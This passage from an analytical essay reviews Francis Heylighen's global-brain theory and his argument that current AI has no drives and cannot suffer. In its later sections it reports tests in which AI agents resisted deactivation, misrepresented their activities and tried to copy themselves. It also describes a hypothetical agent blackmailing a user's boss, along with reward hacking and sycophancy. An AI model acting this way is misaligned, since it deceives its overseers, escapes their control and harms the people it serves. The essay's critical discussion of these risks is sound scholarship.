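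The argument is weakest when it extends these cases to the whole planet. Wikipedia shows that strangers can build something large through a shared text, but its editors also argue on discussion pages, and administrators can lock articles and block users. PageRank collects the judgements of millions, but one company owns the ranking. Stigmergy explains how traces accumulate but does not determine who controls the medium or what they use it for.

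Carlos Gershenson, who developed the idea of the mediator with Heylighen, also applied self-organization to traffic lights. Lights that respond to the cars in front of them, without a central timetable, should reduce the friction between drivers. Researchers can test this by simulating the same traffic under fixed timing and under self-organizing lights, then comparing the waiting times. The global-brain theory has no comparable test, because there is only one planet and no agreed measure of how well it is coordinated.

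### A forecast with a date

Heylighen supports the theory with a model of world population by the researcher Andrey Korotayev and colleagues. *N* is population, *T* is the level of technology, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

The first equation means that population grows towards the number of people that technology can support, *bT*. The second means that technology grows faster when there are more people to invent things and more technology to build on. If population stays close to its limit, so that *N* is roughly *bT*, the two combine into

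dN/dt = cN², which gives N = 1/(c(t* − t)).

This is hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential growth and reaches infinity at a finite time *t**. Each doubling takes half the remaining time. If *t** is 100 years away, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25 and the one after that 12.5.

The full model explains over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. It fails after that because people began to have smaller families. Heylighen suggests that the growth has moved from the number of people to "human potential", meaning people's health, education and ability to innovate. He collects other authors' estimates of when technological growth would become effectively infinite, which range from 2005 to about 2060 and centre on roughly 2040. He puts little weight on the exact year and takes the acceleration as a sign that a new level of organisation is emerging.

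This makes the forecast hard to refute. The model's impressive fit was to population, which can be counted. When population stopped following the curve, Heylighen applied the curve to a quantity that he admits is difficult to measure. One of the dates he lists, 2026, comes from the original population curve and has arrived with population growth slowing. That does not count against him, since he had already given up the population version, but it is not clear what observation would. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) makes more specific predictions for the coming decades, including an automated system for distributing goods, an immune system for computers and a worldwide consensus on values. The first two are concrete enough to check.

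### Is society really an organism?

In the same paper, Heylighen argues that global society is a living system. He relies on autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually remakes its own components. Society meets this definition, he argues, because people and machines produce more people and machines. He compares mines and harvests to eating, transport networks to blood vessels, and sewers to excretion. Communication networks are the nerves, and the global brain develops from them.

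Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists who introduced autopoiesis, restricted the concept to biological organisms. Their definition also requires a system to produce its own boundary, as a cell produces its membrane. Heylighen applies the concept only to global society, because countries and companies depend too much on the outside to qualify. He says that the Earth's atmosphere and crust already give global society a boundary, and that nobody would call a hermit crab less alive for borrowing a shell. But a hermit crab still makes its own skin, so his reply works only if one drops the requirement that a system produce its own boundary.

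His better defence is that whether society is literally an organism matters less than whether it helps to model society "as if" it were one. CLEA likewise calls the global brain its "guiding metaphor". Schmalzried (2025), in *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity*, applies Heylighen's idea to digital currencies and states that such analogies are not empirical proof. The metaphor can suggest good designs, such as the use of Hebb's rule in the learning web, but it does not show that society will develop the other features of a brain.

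The objection Heylighen hears most is that a society organized like a body, with people as its cells, might suppress individuals. This was also the liveliest subject in the Global Brain Group's email discussions. In 2007 he replied with W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as there are disturbances to deal with. A society in which everyone thought alike would have few responses, so a successful superorganism should encourage people to differ. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently when some ants leave the established trails. In his view, the Soviet economy failed because its planners issued commands with little feedback about the results.

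He also compares shared rules to the traffic code, which takes away the freedom to drive on either side of the road but lets people travel safely. He thinks few people would drop out of such a society, because they would lose too much.

These replies show that oppression is inefficient, but not that it won't happen. An inefficient regime can last for decades, and a ruler may prefer control to efficiency. Heylighen also relies on a continuing trend towards freedom and democracy, which could reverse. He says that global integration makes it harder for any one organisation to dominate, yet he expects it to produce monopolies in some industries. And if leaving is so hard that almost no one would consider it, people's staying is poor evidence that they consent. In 1996, he and Bollen had thought it too early to predict a superorganism, but in 2007 he called global integration desirable and "in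 fact, inescapable".

### Challenges and offers

The Global Brain Institute tried to make the theory more formal and more useful. Its central concept was challenge propagation. Heylighen's *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* defines a challenge as a problem or opportunity that prompts someone to act. One person deals with part of it and passes the rest to someone with different skills, and so on until no further improvement is worth the effort.

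He writes what each agent knows as rules of the form *a → b*, meaning "if *a*, then *b*". Each rule has a strength between 0 and 1, which increases when the rule succeeds. A demand is a rule with its first half missing, *? → b*, meaning "what would produce *b*?" The system can work backwards from the demand or forwards from what people have to offer. For example, someone looking for a date might ask Carl, who asks Lisa, who asks three of her friends. Or one of those friends might introduce someone to Lisa, and the introduction might pass through Carl to the person looking. Software could shorten both searches by comparing all the requests and offers at once.

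In the institute's model, a link between two agents grows stronger only when the receiver benefits from what passes along it. That should keep out spam, which recipients don't want, but it protects less against falsehood, because people can enjoy a false story.

Offer networks apply the same approach to the economy. Goertzel proposed them as a way to match offers and demands directly, without money. Suppose a plumber needs maths lessons, a tutor needs childcare and a childminder needs a pipe repaired. No two of them can swap services, but all three can trade in a circle. Heylighen's Offer Network Protocol of 2017 generalises this. It describes agents, their offers and needs, and the "reactions" that turn one resource into another. An algorithm then searches for self-sustaining groups, whose members produce everything they consume.

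Heylighen believes that such a system could in principle resolve poverty, inequality, pollution and economic booms and busts. He calls this scenario "utopian but realizable". Better matching would reduce waste, but it doesn't by itself help people who need a lot and have little to offer. Either others must give to them without return or some rule must redistribute resources, and both raise the political questions that already arise with markets and governments.

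The protocol was a mathematical sketch with a plan for building it. The AI project SingularityNET continued the work after a 2015 workshop at the VUB. SingularityNET's *Offer Network* (2018) describes both the concept and its implementation as "still very much in development". The project's *Chapter 5 Implementation* describes a planned experiment comparing a central search, which knows every offer and demand, with local searches by individual agents. This would test the global-brain theory's prediction that a distributed system can coordinate well without a central planner. SingularityNET also lists a 2017 master's thesis by Zar Goertzel on simulating offer networks. There is no sign of a working exchange with real users, so neither challenge propagation nor the protocol has had a public trial like the learning web's in the 1990s.

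### From "global brain" to "noosphere"

The group's recent events use an older word, "noosphere", popularised by the priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Heylighen had long counted Teilhard's "mystical vision" among the inspirations for the superorganism. CLEA held an art and science symposium called "In the Noosphere" in October 2023, followed by the Global South conference in December 2024. On 26 June 2026 it held the Noosphere Lab, a one-day "public experiment in collective thinking", for a wider audience. CLEA also takes part in the donor-funded noosphere project. Heylighen still describes humanity's next metasystem transition as a "Global Brain", however.

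## What does Heylighen now say about AI values and AI risk?

Heylighen's belief in a global brain shapes his view of AI. He expects people and machines working together to reach intelligence far beyond the human level, and he sees little danger of a single machine seizing power. *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (Heylighen, 2013), published in a book in 2014, predicts a "return to Eden" within a few decades. It names four main dangers on the way, none of which is a hostile AI: failures that cascade through a tightly connected world, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of human abilities through passive living, and a backlash against rapid change. *The Global Brain*, the abstract of a later talk by Heylighen, mentions superintelligent robots only as a subject of "gloom-and-doom predictions".

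On 14 March 2025 Heylighen gave a seminar on what AI "wants". According to CLEA's advance summary (CLEA, 2025), his answer was that language models have no overall goals and are unlikely to develop any, but they cannot avoid having values because they have to prefer some responses to others. He published the full argument in August 2026 in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), where he tried to show that present AI will neither turn on humanity nor suffer. There seems to be no published reply to the paper yet, but philosophers and AI researchers have written a good deal about the steps it relies on.

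### Where values come from

Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, or criteria for rating some options above others. A thirsty animal looks for water, but a river in a drought does not. He explains this difference by autopoiesis, the continual self-production he had earlier attributed to global society. An organism has to keep taking in resources and getting rid of waste, or it dies. Whatever helps this process is good for the organism and whatever hinders it is bad, and he takes this distinction to be the origin of value.

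Evolution has equipped organisms with what the psychologist Donald T. Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal stand-ins for natural selection that reject a bad action before it can kill. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Selectors that evolved later can reject an action further in advance, so a person who sees a thorn bush can avoid it without first feeling pain. The selectors often conflict, as hunger does with the wish to lose weight, and nothing in the organism combines them into a single score.

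This builds on his theory of goals. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, which a biology journal published in 2023, interprets a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor". An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that a system approaches from many starting points. Those starting points form its basin of attraction. If a disturbance pushes the system off course, the system will return as long as it stays inside the basin. "Far from equilibrium" means that the system needs a constant flow of energy, so a marble at rest in a bowl does not have a goal in this sense.

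CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness* uses resilience as the test of whether a system is goal-directed. Circular currents in a heated liquid sustain themselves, but a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy them, so the group does not count them as effectively goal-directed. Its researchers simulate networks of reactions, add or remove ingredients, and see which networks recover. They do not yet know how large or complex a network must be before self-maintaining organisations appear in it.

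### Does an AI need a drive to be dangerous?

According to Heylighen, AI has no self-sustaining process to protect. Data centre staff and equipment keep the electricity flowing, and if the power failed, the model would simply stop. He calls AI "allopoietic", because it produces something other than itself, and "allotelic", because its goals come from its users. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in human texts and then reward the answers people like, which he says gives it "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". He attributes pecking orders, coups and wars to desires that organisms evolved as they competed for resources, and he sees nothing in AI training that would produce the same desires. He is more worried that models selected to please will flatter their users and confirm the delusions of vulnerable people.

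But a task alone may be enough to make a machine resist being switched off, even if it has no evolved drive to do so. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes the claim precise for an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by assigning utilities to outcomes at random, favouring none in advance. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C. One option leads to A, while the other lets the agent choose later between B and C. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the second option is better for two thirds of possible goals. Staying switched on tends to be like the second option because it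 leaves more choices open.

Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim but doubts that it can predict much. If one option keeps A and B open and another keeps C and D open, nobody can tell which the agent will choose without knowing what it wants. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Other philosophers are more sceptical. J. Dmitri Gallow, for example, accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not include power among them.

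*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) discusses tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented their activities and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. These were adversarial tests, so they don't show how often agents do such things in ordinary use. Chin attributes the behaviour to systems pursuing goals with tools and an awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct. If Chin is right, Heylighen could be correct that AI systems lack such an instinct and still be wrong to find that reassuring.

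His own theory of goals makes this harder for him to dismiss. A coding agent that tries one repair after another until a program passes its tests can reach the same end by different routes and correct its errors. Both abilities are among the signs of goal-directedness in his 2022 paper, and the agent shows them without producing any of its own components.

Heylighen cites *The Selfish Machine* by Boudry and Friederich (2025) to support his conclusion. The two philosophers ask whether competition between AI systems would make them selfish, as natural selection did with animals. Boudry thinks the domestication of dogs is a better comparison, because people breed dogs to be friendly and obedient. But the paper explicitly excludes instrumental convergence, so it supports Heylighen only on evolved drives. In *the selfish machine*, a post about the paper, Boudry adds that Friederich is much more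 worried about AI risk than Boudry is.

### Can a chatbot suffer?

Because language models lack this drive, Heylighen also concludes that they have no feelings. He had already discussed this in two March 2026 posts in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*. To feel something, he argues, is to experience a situation as good or bad for one's own life, and no prompt can help or threaten a model in that way. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and nothing happens in the model between prompts. Anxiety in a person changes hormones, digestion and muscle tension, but if a chatbot writes that it is anxious, the only trace is in the text of the conversation, which the user can delete.

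He doubts that a robot body would make much difference, because it consists of inert material and needs only a charged battery. He also thinks people are too quick to see feelings in fluent text. In the 1960s, some users became attached to ELIZA, a simple program that mostly restated what they had typed and asked for more. He says nobody can yet build anything as sensitive as a biological organism, though he does not claim that only organisms can feel.

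All this depends on the premise that feeling requires a self-producing body, which is part of a theory of consciousness he developed with his CLEA colleague Shima Beigi. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on how a system processes information has no reason to accept that premise. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025) reports no consensus on the question and holds that nobody can definitively rule out AI consciousness, now or in the near future. The lack of a lasting trace is also weak evidence. Some sedatives stop patients from remembering a painful procedure, but that doesn't prove they felt nothing. Heylighen is more confident than his argument allows when he advises that worries about AI suffering "can be safely dismissed for the time being."

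### Values learned from text

In the paper, Heylighen thinks language models fall outside the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His reason is that they learn human values and human knowledge together from the same texts. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model is very likely to continue with "morally wrong" and almost certain not to continue with "a type of motor sport".

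He applies this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Heylighen says that even if a language model designing a paperclip factory discovered how to make paperclips from biological tissue, there would be zero probability of it proposing human flesh as a raw material. Nothing in its training, he argues, would make the idea plausible, except perhaps discussions of Bostrom's example. He thinks a model selects each intermediate step because it fits the context and the values the model has learned, not merely because it leads to the goal.

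*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) gives some support to the claim that models absorb moral distinctions. It searched the internal activity of the OLMo family of models for directions that correspond to six kinds of moral concern. The average cosine between these directions was about 0.22 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so the models distinguished the six concerns but also represented something common to them all. They had learned this from text that nobody had labelled by moral category. The study did not test whether the common element is specifically moral or just reflects emotional language.

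However, an AI can represent a value without acting on it, just as a good con artist understands honesty very well without being honest. Human writing also includes thrillers, court records and propaganda, and in a thriller the most plausible next step may be a murder. Heylighen describes an AI that tries to save its user's job by looking for material with which to blackmail the user's boss. To prevent this, he relies on guardrails, which are trained refusals of unethical requests and actions. But these guardrails would be mostly unnecessary if learned values reliably excluded such steps.

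The argument also does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible. In Tarsney's version, the thesis is only that skill at finding means to ends does not guarantee any particular final goals. This can be true even if models learn mostly decent values from mostly decent texts, since other texts or rewards could produce other values. Heylighen acknowledges that users can get around guardrails, and when they do, the same knowledge can help someone make a bomb. He has a better case for claiming that a model trained on human writing is likely to begin with recognisably human values.

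### What the chess figure proves

Heylighen's case against instrumental convergence relies on the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. He illustrates it with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. For a chatbot's answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number is 10²⁰⁰⁰. He concludes that no AI could ever compute a realistic utility function (a formula that scores every outcome), so none could work out the steps to unlimited power.

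The chess figure shows that no computer can choose a move by checking every possible game, but a computer can still pursue a fixed goal well. Chess programs have only one goal, winning, and they beat the best human players. They look a limited distance ahead, estimate how good each resulting position is, and skip lines of play that cannot affect the decision. Looking ahead six moves, counting both players' moves, gives 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning, a standard method, reaches the same decision after checking about 54,000 of them. The program's estimates work much like vicarious selectors, but they all serve the single goal of winning.

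Heylighen grants that more computing power greatly improves performance in chess, coding and theorem proving, but says that shortcuts for such problems don't carry over to an open-ended world. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to plan for termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds. Its plans would also interfere with each other. Replacing wood with metal, for example, would keep out termites but allow rust. He expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns in dealing with societies or markets, where reliable information runs out. For the same reason, he doubts that an AI could become vastly more capable just by rewriting its own code.

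An agent can benefit from more resources without finding the best possible plan or removing every obstacle, which Heylighen rightly says nobody can do. A business owner knows that money will be useful without listing everything it might buy. The frame problem shows that an intelligent system needs some way to ignore what is irrelevant, but not that this filter has to include human ethics. A language model avoids comparing all 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers by choosing one word at a time, which takes about 5 million word scores (500 words × 10,000 options for each), and a model with harmful aims could do the same.

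His evidence on the limits of AI is also quickly becoming outdated. He cites two case studies from summer 2026 in which AI agents did significantly worse than people at open-ended research, but agents have since become much better at research.

### Agents and the alignment problem he accepts

Heylighen mostly describes a chatbot that answers a prompt and then stops. A long-running agent gets an objective, makes a plan, carries it out with software tools and revises it as results come in, sometimes for days. Such an agent can save notes and plans, so it can pursue a goal over time even though its weights are fixed. Developers also train agents by rewarding results, such as a program that passes its tests. This training favours steps because they lead to the goal, which weakens his claim that models choose steps for their plausibility. Heylighen discusses "reward hacking", in which a system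 finds a loophole in the measure of success, but he treats it mainly as a reason not to build AI that maximises a single quantity.

The tests that Chin discusses fit poorly with Heylighen's view. Some agents misrepresented their activities or resisted deactivation, which most human writers on honesty and obedience would condemn. These results do not show that the agents wanted to survive or dominate, but they are evidence against the idea that a model's learned values will reliably keep its intermediate steps acceptable.

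Heylighen could treat these cases as examples of what he considers the real alignment problem, which is to make sure that an AI applies the values it has learned and does not harm others while helping its user. He argues that nobody can solve this by writing down a complete set of rules, because people are unaware of many of their own values. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat. Heylighen puts his trust in better guardrails, written principles and "red teams" of experts who try to make a model misbehave. He also points out that recent chatbots handle moral dilemmas well and are easier to monitor and retrain than people. However, good answers to written dilemmas are only limited evidence of how an agent will behave during a long task.

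He makes one important exception to his optimism. If AI agents could copy themselves with variations, natural selection might favour those that spread best, whether or not they were useful to people. They could then evolve a drive of their own and compete with humans for electricity. He therefore advises against giving agents the ability to replicate, and Boudry likewise warns against letting AI "go feral". The attempts at self-copying that Chin describes are therefore relevant even on Heylighen's own theory, although copying without variation and selection would not produce such a drive. CLEA's account of its research on goals is more hopeful about autonomy, suggesting that AI systems that can set their own goals and values might turn out to be more responsible and ethical.

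### CLEA's seminars and licence project

Heylighen presented a first version of the paper in March 2025, in the seminar that opened CLEA's "AI and Values" series. Later speakers did not all share his assumptions. In June, Beigi spoke about power and "the fiction of values" in AI ethics. In November, according to CLEA's *AI and Values seminar Series* (2025), the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach asked how people could justify their values to artificial agents "potentially more persuasive and rigorous than us". In a separate CLEA seminar in February 2026, Carlos Arleo argued that current training methods produce only superficial conformity, whereas Heylighen expects these methods to become increasingly reliable.

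The centre's most practical work on AI dealt with harms that arise from many separate business decisions, such as the concentration of AI's gains in a few hands, and had little to do with the values of AI models. CLEA's *AI Commons Commitments (AICC), a licence framework for AI deployments* describes the project, which Em Lenartowicz leads. An organisation using AI would adopt standard public-interest terms and could require its suppliers, and anyone building on its work, to do the same. For instance, a hospital that committed to openness about its AI could demand the same of its software supplier, which could pass the demand on. As Lenartowicz describes it in a guest article, *The AI Commons Licence*, the proposal covers six kinds of commons.

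The model for this was "copyleft", a type of software licence that lets people reuse code if they pass on the same terms. Copyleft works because the owner of the code can refuse permission to anyone who won't agree. A hospital has less power over a large AI company, so the scheme would probably need big customers or many small ones acting together. CLEA's record of the project lists a 15-member working group, a draft standard, several papers and presentations in Rotterdam and Geneva, but no organisation that has adopted the terms. In November 2026 the framework moved from CLEA to AI Commons, where it continues as Deployment Commitments.
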